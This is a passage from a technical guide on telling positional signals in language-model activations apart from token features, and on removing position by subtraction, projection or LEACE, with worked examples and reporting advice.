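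Sampling error may also be obscuring an orderly curve in the cloud. Averaging over 64 passages leaves about an eighth of the original spread between texts, which is probably far more than the difference between positions 1,000 and 1,001. The positional signal is probably weak too, since Song and Zhong found it much less prominent in the related Llama 2 than in GPT-2. The TinyLlama measurements averaged over about 500 times as many texts as Ning and colleagues used, and the later positions did separate. The models differ, so this doesn't prove that more texts would separate the positions in LLaMA-7B's cloud, but it makes sampling error a likely explanation.

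No published measurement appears to show a helix in the residual stream of a small rotary model. The TinyLlama plots come closest, but *Exploring Context Window of Large Language Models via Decomposed Positional Vectors* describes only evenly spread positions, which any smooth curve could produce. The known mechanisms also give no particular reason to expect a helix. Dilution of the start token places positions along a line, crowded together at one end, and combining such signals from many heads could produce a curve that bends without turning back on itself.

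Pythia-160m would be a good model to test. One could split several thousand random sequences of 2,048 tokens into two equal groups, average the model's activations at each position within each group, leaving out position 0, and then take the dot product of each mean from one group with each mean from the other. Because the two groups have independent sampling errors, those errors would not inflate the similarities. As with GPT-2's position vectors, a similarity that falls with distance and then rises again would point to a coil. Pythia's public snapshots include the untrained model, which already has a causal mask, so repeating the measurement on it would show how much of the shape exists before training.

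## Recognising position in what looks like a token feature

Position can end up unnoticed in the results of experiments that look for facts about tokens.

### Cosine similarity

Take two unrelated tokens whose embeddings have length 3 and are at right angles to each other. Put both at the same position in different texts, and let the position vector have length 2 and be at right angles to both embeddings. Each sum has length √(9 + 4) = √13, and their dot product is 2² = 4, which comes entirely from the position vector. The cosine is therefore

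4/13 ≈ 0.31

although the cosine between the embeddings is 0. Position also makes identical tokens look different:

| | Same position | Position vectors at right angles | Opposite position vectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same token | 1.00 | 0.69 | 0.38 |
| Unrelated tokens | 0.31 | 0.00 | −0.31 |

Position vectors half a turn apart on a circle are opposite, so a word compared with itself at that distance has a cosine similarity of 0.38, barely more than two unrelated words at the same position. Varying both positions while holding the pair of tokens fixed tests whether position affects the similarity. At GPT-2's input, this test needs only the model's weights. Subtracting each position vector before taking the cosine gives 1 for identical tokens and 0 for unrelated ones throughout the table. Later layers require position means instead of position vectors.

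Later layers have another problem, which can swamp this one. Timkey and van Schijndel (2021), in *All Bark and No Bite*, split the cosine of two activations u and v into one contribution per coordinate,

u_i v_i / (‖u‖ ‖v‖)

and averaged the contributions over 500,000 random pairs of tokens from Wikipedia. After GPT-2's last layer the average cosine is 0.885, and three of the 768 coordinates supply 97% of it. Without those three, the cosine explains only 23% of the variance in the original cosine, so the pairs that look similar are largely different pairs. At the input the corresponding figure is 99.6%.

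They report that such coordinates correlate strongly with absolute position and with punctuation. Ran-Milo and colleagues found extreme values in the same number of coordinates, three, at GPT-2's position 0, but position 0 can't explain the average by itself. The texts were 128 tokens long, so only about 1.6% of random pairs include a token from position 0, and the coordinates must be large at ordinary positions as well.

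GPT-2's position vectors are spread over about 40 coordinates, so removing three leaves most of the position signal in both versions of the cosine. The 99.6% at the input therefore doesn't mean that position has no effect there.

Timkey and van Schijndel standardise each coordinate by subtracting its mean and dividing by its standard deviation, after which cosine similarity agrees better with human judgments of word similarity. Standardising stops a few coordinates from dominating, but it doesn't remove position. A coordinate's correlation with position doesn't change, because standardising only shifts and rescales the coordinate.

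When a correction improves cosine similarity, the improvement is also only weak evidence that position was distorting it, because position is one of several possible causes. *Anisotropy Decides Cosine vs. Rank Metrics for Text Embeddings* (Parupudi, 2026) compared 19 similarity measures on 19 models. In nine of the models, including GPT-2 and Pythia-410M, a single coordinate holds more than 1% of the variance. Comparing the rank order of the coordinates instead of their values raised the correlation with the benchmark scores by 0.053 in those nine models. In the other ten, the best alternative to cosine gained only 0.001. Deleting the dominant directions restored most of cosine's lost performance, but Parupudi notes that it also removes whatever else lies along them.

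### Outlier coordinates

Luo, Kulmizev and Mao (2020), in *Positional Artefacts Propagate Through Masked Language Model Embeddings*, traced outlier coordinates in BERT and RoBERTa to the position vectors. In BERT, 96.6% of token activations have their smallest value in coordinate 557. In RoBERTa, every activation has its largest value in coordinate 588. The same coordinates are extreme in the position vectors, though in BERT this is true only of the vector for position 0. In RoBERTa, 99.8% of the position vectors after the first few have their largest value in coordinate 588.

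To test the connection, Luo and colleagues trained RoBERTa from scratch with and without position vectors. The model with position vectors developed an outlier, this time in coordinate 81, and the model without them did not. However, the model without them also learned little about language, with a perplexity of 354 compared with 4.3 for the other, so the missing outlier could result from that general failure.

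A coordinate can come from the position vectors and still carry little information about a token's position, because its value may be extreme at almost every position. In BERT, the outlier belongs to one position at the input but appears at nearly every token after the first LayerNorm, whose learned weight for that coordinate is among the largest.

Luo and colleagues argue that the outliers encode position, because a linear probe that predicts position relies on them. They measured reliance as |w_i v_i|, the size of the probe's weight times the coordinate's value, and the outliers scored highest in every layer. But the probe had no bias term, and a large, nearly constant coordinate can serve as one, for instance by making early positions more likely in a dataset of short sentences. Such a coordinate would score high without distinguishing any two tokens. A more direct test is to average the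 coordinate at each position over many texts and check whether the averages differ.

Setting the outliers to zero improved comparisons between words. On the task of judging whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences, accuracy based on cosine similarity rose from 67.5% to 68.4% for BERT and from 69.0% to 69.9% for RoBERTa. Trained classifiers gained almost nothing, probably because, unlike cosine similarity, they can learn to give an unhelpful coordinate little weight.

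### Principal components and clusters

Song and Zhong found that in GPT-2's first eight layers, the strongest direction in the activations on ordinary text is almost purely positional. A two-dimensional PCA plot of words from those layers may therefore mostly reflect the words' positions in the text. If every prompt in an experiment lists three animals and then three tools, the plot could show two clean groups that look like categories of meaning but come from word position.

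Colouring the points by position is the quickest check. For a number, take the scores on one component, average them at each position, and compute

share = variance of the position averages / variance of all the scores

A share near 1 means that the component sorts tokens by position. Estimating the share reliably requires a fair number of tokens at each position, because averages over n tokens differ by chance and give a share of about 1/n even where position has no effect. With five tokens per position, the share due to chance is about 20%.

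Besides token index, another kind of position to colour by is the sentence a token belongs to. *Give it Space! Explicit Disentangling of Positional and Semantic Representations in Encoders* describes a model that keeps absolute position in a separate stream of 48 numbers. Two principal components account for about 90% of that stream's variance, and tokens from the same sentence cluster together, more tightly in deeper layers. An ordinary model could contain similar clusters, mixed with non-positional information. Since the words of a sentence usually share a topic, it would be easy to mistake such a cluster for a topic.

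Prompts that put each category at each position equally often avoid the animal and tool problem. With existing data, one can instead run PCA only on tokens from a single position. Any groups that still appear don't come from the token index.

### What a probe can learn from position alone

A probe can use position to predict any label that correlates with it. Suppose 90% of the subjects in a set of sentences fall within the first three positions, but only 20% of the objects do. If the two classes are equally common, the rule "early means subject" is right 85% of the time. A probe on the activations that reaches 88% accuracy is 38 points above chance but only three points above this rule, which ignores the words.

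For each position in a new text, the position-only baseline predicts the label that was most common at that position in the training texts. Its accuracy on any dataset measures how well position alone predicts the labels. An untrained model is no substitute, because a probe on a model with random weights may be much less accurate than this baseline.

Randomising the prompts can remove the correlation altogether. *Shifting Mechanisms* (2026) probes models on lists of 20 statements of the form "the {object} is in Box {letter}". One probe reads the activation at the box letter and predicts which of 82 objects is in the box. Each prompt assigns objects to places at random, so position doesn't help, and any accuracy above chance (about 1.2%) must come from something else. A second probe predicts the statement's place in the list, where chance is 5%. If the object names have similar numbers of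 tokens, that place nearly determines the token index, so success on this probe couldn't show whether the model counts statements or only has a rough code for token position.

### When the model counts words

Models may also build their own position codes over units other than tokens. In *Tiny Mech Interp Projects*, Nanda (2023) tested whether GPT-2 small represents which word of a sequence a token belongs to. Each prompt had a fixed opening of about 19 tokens followed by seven random English words, each one to three tokens long. Nanda trained a logistic regression to predict each word's index, from 0 to 6, from the residual stream after layer 3 at the word's last token. The test prompts used words that were not in the training prompts.

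The probe worked, though its predictions were clear for the first few words and much messier for later ones. The predictions also differed between tokens at the same token position and tended towards the correct word, which position alone could not produce.

Nanda gives no overall accuracy and warns that the design did not balance token position, but the effect of this imbalance can be calculated. Word lengths of 1, 2 and 3 tokens were equally likely, so the last token of word 0 is equally likely to be the first, second or third token after the opening. Adding the lengths of subsequent words gives the distributions for their last tokens. Choosing the most likely word at each position gives an accuracy of 55%, compared with 14% for guessing.

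A second cue raises the accuracy further. Every word in these prompts begins with a space, so a word whose last token begins with a space has only one token. A rule that uses both the position and this cue is right 61% of the time, still without any representation of word order. Nanda mentions the cue as a limitation, but notes that it doesn't readily explain correct guesses for words in the middle.

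Baldwin and Newkirk (2024), in *Probing for Emergent Relative Word Representation in GPT-2*, repeated the experiment with ten random words and got 75% accuracy. Their words came from a list of the 10,000 most common in English, many of which are single tokens, so position is probably a strong guide to word index there too. They compared the result with the 10% expected from guessing and acknowledged the correlation between position and word index.

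Their results on natural text are more convincing. They used passages of several sentences and labelled each token by how far into its sentence the word came, in ten groups of roughly equal size. The third word of a sentence can then be almost anywhere in the passage, which weakens the link between position in the sentence and token position. The probe reached 63% on a general corpus of English and 45% on presidential speeches, while a probe on an untrained model got about 10%. A position-only baseline would still be useful, since the first sentence of every passage starts at the same place.

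Averaging by token index misses a word-index code, just as it misses which sentence a token is in. Subtracting position means from the activations removes the token index but leaves most of the word index, which could be mistaken for information about the words themselves. To isolate the word index, one could use only tokens at one fixed position, with equal numbers from each word index and with final words of equal length. The probe could then rely on neither position nor the space cue.

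### Neurons that respond to position

Voita, Ferrando and Nalmpantis (2023), in *Neurons in Large Language Models*, found MLP neurons in Meta's OPT models that activate only at the first few positions. A researcher who looked only at the texts that activate such a neuron would see titles, bylines and opening phrases, and might well call it a title neuron.

To find positional neurons systematically, Voita and colleagues recorded how often each neuron activates at each of 2,048 positions. If f_t is the frequency at position t, f is the overall frequency and T is the number of positions, the mutual information between activation and position is

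I = (1/T) Σ_t [ f_t log(f_t / f) + (1 − f_t) log((1 − f_t) / (1 − f)) ]

It is zero when the frequency is the same everywhere. They counted a neuron as positional if I was above 0.05. This cut-off favours neurons that are active about half of the time, as some invented neurons show (with natural logarithms):

| Neuron's behaviour | Mutual information | Share of the maximum possible |
|---|---|---|
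| Always active in the first half, never in the second | 0.693 | 100% |
| Active only at the first 20 positions, in every text | 0.055 | 100% |
| Active only at the first 10 positions, in every text | 0.031 | 100% |
| Active 60% of the time in the first half, 40% in the second | 0.020 | 3% |

The third neuron depends only on position, but its I falls below the cut-off. Dividing I by its maximum for a neuron with the same overall frequency, as in the last column, would identify the neuron as positional.

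In the smallest OPT model, with 125 million parameters, the second layer has ten neurons that each respond to certain ranges of positions. Together they cover the whole context, and none is redundant. The pattern was the same on Wikipedia, mathematics problems and computer code, which is good evidence that the neurons respond to position, since these texts have few words in common. Oscillating neurons like these are the most common positional neurons in models below 6.7 billion parameters and are absent from the larger ones.

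The 125-million-parameter design also develops positional neurons when trained without position encoding, but they do not oscillate. Most of them indicate whether a position is before or after some point. A rotary model also receives no position vectors, so it could plausibly contain such neurons, and the check is worth running on Pythia.

Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024), in *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, followed the same procedure on GPT-2 models that Stanford trained from five random seeds. They found neurons with various positional patterns, concentrated in the first three layers. Some of these recur across seeds. Two neurons in different models can have highly correlated activations because both depend on position, so this correlation doesn't by itself show that a neuron responds to words.

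For token explanations, Gurnee and colleagues used a score that measures how much of a neuron's variance disappears once its activations are sorted by a yes-or-no label:

score = 1 − [(1 − β) σ²(v | no) + β σ²(v | yes)] / σ²(v)

A label can be scored by the fraction of the variance in a neuron's activation that it explains. Suppose a neuron outputs 1 at the first 100 positions of every 1,000-token text and 0 elsewhere, and that 30% of the tokens at those first positions are title words, which never occur later. The label "title word" scores only 0.28, but a list of examples would look persuasive because every title word activates the neuron. The label "first 100 positions" scores 1. A token explanation should therefore be compared with a positional one on the same data.

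### Features in sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder rewrites each activation as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. A feature is one of those directions together with its strength,

f_i(x) = max(0, w_i · x + b_i)

(some versions use a different cut-off). Researchers usually name a feature after the tokens that activate it most.

Chughtai and Lau (2024), in *Understanding positional features in layer 0 SAEs*, examined an autoencoder with 24,576 features trained on GPT-2 small's input. With 50,257 tokens and 128 positions in the autoencoder's training texts, there are only about 6.4 million possible input activations, so they could calculate every feature's response to each one.

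Chughtai and Lau scored each feature by averaging its strength over all tokens at each position and taking the highest average. Only about 50 features had a substantial score, and these responded almost equally to every token, which makes them clearly positional. Nearly all features depended on position or on the token, but not on both. Chughtai and Lau expect this separation only at the input, before attention mixes positional and token information.

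Most positional features cover a range of neighbouring positions, but the first few positions have features of their own, sometimes several each. This fits the geometry of GPT-2's position vectors, which are widely spread at the start of the context and very similar to their neighbours later on. An autoencoder trained to use few features is unlikely to learn separate features for two nearly identical vectors.

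Before negative values are set to zero, a positional feature's value roughly follows a sine wave, but it rises above zero only once in 128 positions. Past position 128, where the autoencoder had no training data, features for early positions start to activate again. The coil probably explains this, since a feature tuned to one position will also respond a full turn later unless the height along the coil keeps its value below zero.

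Token features also fail in this range. One that should respond to arrows such as "->" also activates on the fragment "leep" late in the context. Anyone using an autoencoder on GPT-2 should therefore check the length of text it was trained on before interpreting a surprising activation. Chughtai and Lau say autoencoders for Pythia don't seem to have this problem.

Chughtai and Lau's score can't detect a token feature that works in only part of the text. In an invented example, a feature has a cut-off of 0.8, " sofa" contributes 1.0, " couch" contributes 0.6, and position contributes a wave between −0.3 and 0.3. Then " sofa" activates the feature at 73% of positions and " couch" at 27%. The strongest examples would all contain " sofa", and they wouldn't show that position keeps the feature from activating on most occurrences of " couch".

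A two-way analysis of variance over tokens and positions reveals when an apparent token feature also depends on position. Suppose a feature responds only to one token, and only in the first half of the context. The token accounts for about 50% of the feature's variance, the interaction between token and position for another 50%, and position alone for about 0.001%, because the feature is zero on the other 50,256 tokens at every position. A feature may therefore depend heavily on position even if position alone explains none of its variance, so the interaction must be checked separately. Single-token features are the most likely to show this split. *Single-Token Features as Extreme Monosemanticity*, a study of 3.5 million features from five models, finds them concentrated at the lowest layer.

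Activations in later layers depend on context, so the full grid of tokens and positions no longer exists. Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025) used correlations instead in *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*. They studied features of Gemma 2 2B, a rotary model, that are active on more than 10% of tokens. For 5,000 texts of 1,024 tokens, they computed the rank correlation between the activation along each feature's direction and the token's distance from the start of the text, from the last newline and from the last full stop. They called a feature positional if any of these correlations was above 0.4 or below −0.4.

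Features that track the distance from the start of the text occur throughout the model, while those that track position within sentences and paragraphs occur mainly in the first ten layers. But a rank correlation detects only a steady rise or fall, so a feature active only in the middle of the context would score about zero, as would most of the localised features that Chughtai and Lau found in GPT-2. Averaging each feature's activation at each position would detect both steady trends and localised activity.

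### Choosing a control

Five controls cover most of these cases.

| Control | If the result is about tokens | If it is about position | What can mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same token at many positions | it stays nearly constant | it changes with position | LayerNorm makes even a pure token signal vary somewhat in strength |
| Same position with many tokens | it changes with the token | it stays nearly constant | a token feature that works at only some positions passes |
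| Shuffled text | it moves with the token | it stays in place | anything that depends on context disappears |
| Held-out positions | a probe keeps working | a probe fails or always gives one answer | a smooth position code can carry over to nearby positions |
| Position-only baseline | the probe does clearly better | the probe does no better | the excess may come from another kind of position, such as word index |

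Held-out positions should form a continuous block, so that a probe can't pass by interpolating between neighbouring training positions. For example, a probe trained on positions 100 to 299 could be tested on positions 400 to 599.

Feeding GPT-2 different position numbers changes a token's position without changing the text. *Give it Space! Explicit Disentangling of Positional and Semantic Representations in Encoders* uses random shifts of this kind during training to break the link between tokens and positions. The same method can be used to test a trained model, but some token should remain at position 0. Ran-Milo and colleagues found that replacing that position's vector almost abolishes the attention sink, so the results would otherwise reflect a disrupted model.

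Shifting all the position indices equally has no effect in Pythia, because rotary attention depends only on the differences between them. Testing the effect of position therefore requires moving the text by putting filler before it. The filler changes what the tokens can attend to, so it should vary between trials to average out the effects of its content.

### When position belongs in the feature

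Some features depend on position because the model's task does. Sun and colleagues point out, for example, that distance into the sentence is useful for predicting full stops. *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations* (2026) tests autoencoder features against concepts that pair a word with a grammatical position, such as "actor" as the subject. A feature for that pairing should not activate when "actor" is the object, and removing its dependence on position would destroy what it represents.

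The sentences used in a test have to separate grammatical role from token index. Consider how three kinds of feature would respond to the word "actor":

| Sentence | Token feature | Subject feature | Feature for the second token |
|---|---|---|---|
| The actor saw the critic. | active | active | active |
| Late that night the actor saw the critic. | active | active | silent |
| The critic saw the actor. | active | silent | silent |

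The subject moves in the second sentence but keeps its role. Only the feature tied to the token index responds differently, and in the third sentence it would respond to "critic" instead.

Nanda describes a similar result from earlier work on how GPT-2 small completes sentences about two people, one of whom gives something to the other. Part of the mechanism passes on whether the correct name came first or second. This signal still worked when researchers transferred it between prompts whose names were at different token positions, so it encodes the order of the names rather than their token indices.

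Sun and colleagues applied the same logic to a feature that tracks the distance from the start of a paragraph. They had identified it by its correlation with the last newline, so it might have been tracking only the distance from the last newline character. When they inserted extra newlines that changed the formatting but not the paragraphs, the feature did not reset.

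## Removing position from activations and testing what was removed

When position affects a result about tokens, researchers can remove positional information from the activations and repeat the analysis. They usually subtract each position's mean or project out a positional subspace, and these two methods remove different things.

### Subtraction and projection

Subtraction uses the position means that *Uncovering hidden geometry in Transformers via disentangling position and context* defines:

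h′ = h − pos_t

Afterwards the activations at every position t average to the overall mean μ. Effects that depend on the token and the position together remain.

Projection needs a few chosen directions, usually the top principal components of the position means. With these as the columns of V,

h′ = h − VVᵀ(h − μ)

This removes all variation along those directions, including whatever they held about tokens.

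In the invented example below, activations have two coordinates and an overall mean of zero. The mean activation is (−3, 0) at the early position and (3, 0) at the late one, so position's only principal direction is the first coordinate.

| Token | Original | Subtraction | Projection | LEACE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noun, early | (−2, 1) | (1, 1) | (0, 1) | (0.4, 1) |
| Noun, late | (4, 3) | (1, 3) | (0, 3) | (1.2, 3) |
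| Verb, early | (−4, −1) | (−1, −1) | (0, −1) | (−0.4, −1) |
| Verb, late | (2, −3) | (−1, −3) | (0, −3) | (−1.2, −3) |

Subtraction keeps the difference between nouns and verbs in the first coordinate, and projection erases it. Neither changes the second coordinate, where nouns and verbs are 2 apart early in the text and 6 apart late. Projection would remove this interaction between position and part of speech only if it were in the first coordinate.

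The leftover interaction matters if someone later studies nouns alone. Early nouns have a 1 in the second coordinate and late nouns have a 3, so a linear probe can recover position perfectly within that group even though the overall position means are equal. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) also distinguishes between erasing a concept across a whole dataset and erasing it within each group.

### Least-squares concept erasure

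The last column of the table shows a third option, least-squares concept erasure, from *LEACE* (2023). The paper proves that no linear classifier can beat a constant guess at a label exactly when all the label's classes have the same mean activation. It then derives the smallest edit that achieves this, among linear maps plus a constant shift:

h′ = h − W⁺PW(h − μ)

W rescales the activations so that all directions have equal variance and are uncorrelated. P picks out the directions that still vary with the label, and W⁺ undoes the rescaling. In the example, the first coordinate is partly predictable from the second, so LEACE replaces it with that prediction, 0.4 times the second coordinate. Some of the difference between nouns and verbs remains. The mean squared change is 9.2, compared with 10 for projection.

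Subtraction changes the activations even less, by 9, because it uses each token's position, whereas LEACE applies one formula to every activation. EleutherAI's *Oracle LEACE* derives the smallest possible edit when the label is known for every input. If each position is its own class, that edit subtracts the position mean.

Subtraction can also make position easier to read with nonlinear methods. Suppose a coordinate is always 0 or 1, and is 1 for 50% of early tokens and 60% of late ones. After subtraction, early tokens have values of 0.05 or 1.05 and late tokens have −0.05 or 0.95, so the value reveals whether a token is early or late. EleutherAI found that networks trained from scratch on data edited in this way often extracted the label better than networks trained on the original data. Unlike a frozen model, a flexible probe can adapt to such traces.

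LEACE needs adjustment for a variable with as many values as position. When *LEACE* erased 18 part-of-speech classes from BERT, it removed 17 dimensions. Treating each of GPT-2's 1,024 positions as a class could require removing 1,023 dimensions, but the activations have only 768. Sampling error alone would make the estimated means for each position vary in all 768 dimensions, so LEACE would replace every activation with the overall mean.

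One solution is to group positions. Using sixteen blocks of 64 positions removes at most 15 dimensions, but position within a block can survive. Another is to use numbers as labels, which the method allows if the probe is scored by squared error. Using the position number alone removes one dimension. On a helix, that removes the steady drift and leaves most of the coil, so the label should also include a sine and cosine at the coil's frequency. The label can instead be each position's scores on the first few principal components. LEACE then removes the activation's components along the same directions as projection, but replaces them with values predicted from the rest of the activation.

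### Layer, directions and texts

The position means must be computed at the same point in the model as the activations they are subtracted from. GPT-2's first layer changes how position is encoded, so the rows of the position matrix shouldn't be subtracted from later activations. Software can also cause a mismatch. Jiang (2026), in *Refit the Probe*, points out that the standard list of layer outputs for Pythia's architecture ends with a vector taken after the final LayerNorm, while an intervention on the last layer changes the residual stream before that LayerNorm.

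Removing more directions from the activations erases more positional information, but also more information about the tokens. Three directions hold about 90% of the variance in GPT-2 small's position vectors, but the rest may include the high-frequency waves that distinguish neighbouring positions. Results are therefore worth reporting for several numbers of removed directions.

The correction should be tested on different texts from those used to estimate the means. Subtracting an average over n texts from one of those texts also removes 1/n of what is distinctive about it, or 25% with four texts. The position means of those texts also become exactly zero, so a check for leftover position passes automatically. *LEACE* used about 4.2 million tokens to fit its edits to the Pythia models and another 4.2 million to evaluate them.

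### Position 0

An extreme activation at the first position can distort the correction at every other position. *Attention Sinks as Spectral Spikes* (2026) measured two language models on 512-token passages and found a coordinate as large as 17,536 at the first token. If every passage had that value there, the coordinate's overall mean would rise by about 34. The correction replaces each position's mean with the overall mean μ, so every ordinary token would gain about that much in the coordinate, making the tokens look more alike. Leaving position 0 out of μ avoids this. Pythia-160m probably has the same problem, since *Understanding the Importance of Massive Activations through Adversarial Robustness* (2026) finds that extreme values emerge in its early layers and persist in the residual stream.

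Editing the first position in a running model is riskier. In *Massive Activations in Large Language Models*, Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024) set the few extreme values in LLaMA2-13B to zero, which raised the model's perplexity on Wikipedia text from 4.88 to 5,729. Setting them to their averages instead left perplexity at 4.88. GPT-2 also has such values, but only at the starting token. The μ in the projection formula doesn't preserve them, because it is an average over all positions. A projection should either skip position 0 or keep that position's mean.

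The rotary version of TinyLlama in *Exploring Context Window of Large Language Models via Decomposed Positional Vectors* was just as sensitive. Removing pos_t from the first four tokens in the attention steps raised perplexity from 6.06 to over 1,000, while removing it from roughly the next 250 tokens raised perplexity only to 6.11. Removing both pos_t and μ from the first four tokens did much less harm, raising perplexity to 12.28. Heads put heavy weight on these tokens, so a likely explanation is that leaving μ in them adds too much of the average vector to later positions.

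### Checking that the information is gone

Deleting the direction a probe uses may leave the same information elsewhere. Suppose an activation stores a value y twice, as (y, y), and a probe reads the first coordinate. Deleting that coordinate makes the probe fail, but a new probe can read y from the second. Jiang uses this example to explain results from small models trained on tasks such as tracking bracket depth. In one transformer, a probe was 100% accurate before the deletion and a newly trained probe was 100% accurate afterward, yet the model lost nearly a third of its task accuracy.

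A drop in performance, or the lack of one, therefore doesn't show whether the model needed the information. Jiang instead kept deleting directions until no new linear probe could beat chance. In two pretrained models, this removed 71% and 89% of task accuracy, compared with under 3% for random subspaces of the same size.

Training a new position probe on corrected activations from new texts tests whether the correction removed position. If the correction is applied in a running model, later layers need the same test, because the causal mask can supply position again. *LEACE* handles this by fitting an edit at one layer and applying it before fitting the edit at the next layer up. The probe should be scored by its loss because, as *Erasing the Wrong Thing* notes, a linear probe can rank examples better than chance even when the class means are equal.

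### Random deletions and putting position back

Deleting enough directions from a model's activations damages the model, whatever those directions represent. Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer (2025), in *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE*, removed grammatical relations from BERT's activations and measured how often it still predicted the right word. An older method that deletes one probe direction after another cut accuracy from 94% to 9%. But deleting the same number of random directions, 779, cut it to 5%, so the first drop is not evidence that BERT uses grammatical relations. Accuracy fell to 79% when 41 directions based on class means were deleted, but stayed at 94% when 41 random ones were.

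A random control with the same number of directions isn't always a fair comparison, because two random directions out of 768 hold about 0.3% of an activation's squared length on average, and a chosen pair may hold far more. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) acknowledges this weakness in its own random control, which also used only one draw. Jiang adds random directions whose variance is within 20% of the chosen direction's. *Leaving the Cave by Breaking the Symmetry* (2026) averages over five random subspaces and keeps the mean activation in place during each deletion.

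Dobrzeniecka and colleagues also gave the deleted labels back to the model. After the deletion based on class means, this restored accuracy to about 97%, which suggests that the missing labels had caused most of the drop. A similar control for position would be

h′ = h − VVᵀ(h − μ − pos_t)

One test restores the average position signal in the deleted directions, but not the token content. If the model recovers, it needed position from those directions. Otherwise, the damage came from something else they carried.

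### Deleting position to stop copying

Wang deleted two directions at a time from the residual stream and measured how well models could still copy. Each prompt has a start token, 128 random tokens and a repeat of those 128. The induction gain is the average loss on the first block minus the average loss on the second. GPT-2 small's loss falls from 12.56 nats on the first block to 0.25 on the second, because it can predict the repeat by copying.

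One pair of directions consisted of the top two principal components of position. These came from the position matrix in GPT-2 and from averaged activations in Pythia. Wang chose another pair by looking at which directions the attention heads use:

1. Take the query, key, value and output matrices of every head, along with the token embeddings, the output matrix and, in GPT-2, the position matrix. For any direction v, compute the share of each matrix X's squared weights that lies along it, ‖Xᵀv‖² / ‖X‖².
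2. Add up these shares, so that every matrix counts equally, and find the ten perpendicular directions with the highest totals.
3. For each of the ten, divide the share of position along it by the share of the token embeddings along it. Keep the two directions with the highest ratios.

The last step can skip a direction with a strong position signal. A direction that holds 20% of position and 2% of the token embeddings has a ratio of 10. One that holds 5% and 0.1% has a ratio of 50, so the step chooses it instead.

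Wang removed each pair of directions before every layer and before the output matrix, using x − VVᵀx, which also removes the mean along those directions. The table gives the share of the induction gain that each removal eliminated and how much it raised the loss on ordinary text, in nats.

| Model | Top position directions: gain lost | Text loss | Directions chosen by head use: gain lost | Text loss | Random directions: gain lost |
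|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 31.3% | +0.4 | 92.3% | +1.6 | 0.2% |
| GPT-2 medium | 2.3% | +0.1 | 82.5% | +3.4 | 1.3% |
| GPT-2 large | 2.0% | +0.0 | 81.8% | +1.3 | 0.1% |
| Pythia-160m | 32.1% | +4.2 | 95.8% | +8.1 | 3.0% |
| Pythia-2.8B | 87.9% | +6.5 | 85.9% | +9.7 | 0.2% |
| Pythia-6.9B | 68.1% | +9.3 | 89.5% | +8.6 | 0.2% |

The random column is the median of five draws. Wang excluded a seventh model, GPT-Neo-125M, because removing random pairs destroyed 60 to 98% of its gain. A single coordinate holds 43% of the variance in that model's residual stream. A random plane typically has a cosine of about 0.05 with any given coordinate, so deleting the plane spreads about 5% of that coordinate's value over the others. When that value is very large, this could be enough to disrupt the model.

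### Variance and use

In the GPT-2 models, the directions along which position varies most are clearly different from the ones copying depends on most. In GPT-2 small, the planes spanned by these two sets of directions are separated by angles of 66° and 86°, so they overlap little. A direction can account for much of the variance in the position matrix but have little effect on later heads, as the weights suggested for the input helix.

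Copying may still depend on position even though deleting the top position directions has little effect. The third component of the helix remains, as do the codes that GPT-2 writes in new directions after its first layer. The model also gets information about order from the causal mask. If each group of ten neighbouring positions shares one averaged position vector, GPT-2 small's sharpest previous-token head still attends to the previous token almost exactly as before. That head, in the fifth layer, relies on signals from previous-token heads in earlier layers.

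Position helps to pick out the pair chosen by head use. In Pythia-160m, deleting the two directions with the highest totals, chosen without considering position, destroyed only 46% of the gain. But the ratio favours directions with little token content as well as directions with a lot of position, so this comparison doesn't show which property made the difference.

### Damage beyond copying

The rise in text loss makes the Pythia results hard to interpret, because it shows that the model has lost much more than copying. At roughly four bytes per token, a rise of 8.1 nats per token is 2.9 bits per byte. *LEACE* reports a loss of 0.90 bits per byte for the intact Pythia-160m, and 2.66 for a predictor that uses only token frequencies. After Wang's deletion, Pythia-160m would have a loss of about 3.8, far worse than that predictor.

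In Pythia-2.8B, the plane chosen by head use is nearly perpendicular to the plane of the top position directions, yet deleting either destroys about the same share of the gain. Wang also found that deleting the top two principal components of ordinary activations destroyed 78% of the gain, and deleting the two largest coordinates destroyed 84%. All four deletions raised text loss by at least 6.5 nats. Copying in this model fails when any of several heavily used planes is deleted, so its failure is weak evidence of what a particular plane does.

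The attention sink may account for some of the damage. Wang's estimate of position in Pythia includes the start token, and the deletion formula does not preserve the overall mean or the start token's own mean. In Pythia-6.9B, the plane chosen by head use has a direction whose cosine with the plane of the two largest coordinates is 0.84. In Pythia-2.8B, the highest such cosine is only 0.21, so this explanation may not apply to every model. Repeating the deletions without changing the start token would test the explanation.

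GPT-2 small provides better evidence. Wang's deletion raised its second-block loss from 0.25 to 11.89 nats but hardly changed its first-block loss, which went from 12.56 to 12.84. In the Pythia models, the deletion raised first-block loss by 2.8 to 4.0 nats. Deleting the top two principal components of GPT-2 small's activations destroyed nearly as much of the gain, 87.4%, but raised first-block loss to 18.40.

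Even in GPT-2 small, the deletion affects more than copying. Wang also froze the outputs of 30 heads, including all five known induction heads, at their averages. This destroyed 94.7% of the gain but raised text loss by only 0.51 nats. Losing the ability to copy therefore seems to raise text loss by about half a nat at most, whereas the deletion raised it by 1.6. The remaining 1.1 nats must come mainly from damage to other functions that use the same two directions. Restoring the position signal without the token content would show how much of either loss is due to position.

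### Reporting a position-corrected result

- Name the model and the layer, and say whether the activations come from before or after LayerNorm.
- Give the correction's formula, including what happens to the mean. For a projection, add the number of directions and the share of position variance they hold.
- State how many texts the position means come from, and test on different ones.
- Say how the correction treats position 0 and any start token.
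- Show the token result before and after the correction, and after deleting random directions matched in number and in variance.
- Train a new position probe on the corrected activations, both overall and within the token groups being compared.
- If the correction was applied inside a running model, report the change in ordinary text loss and the result of putting the position signal back.
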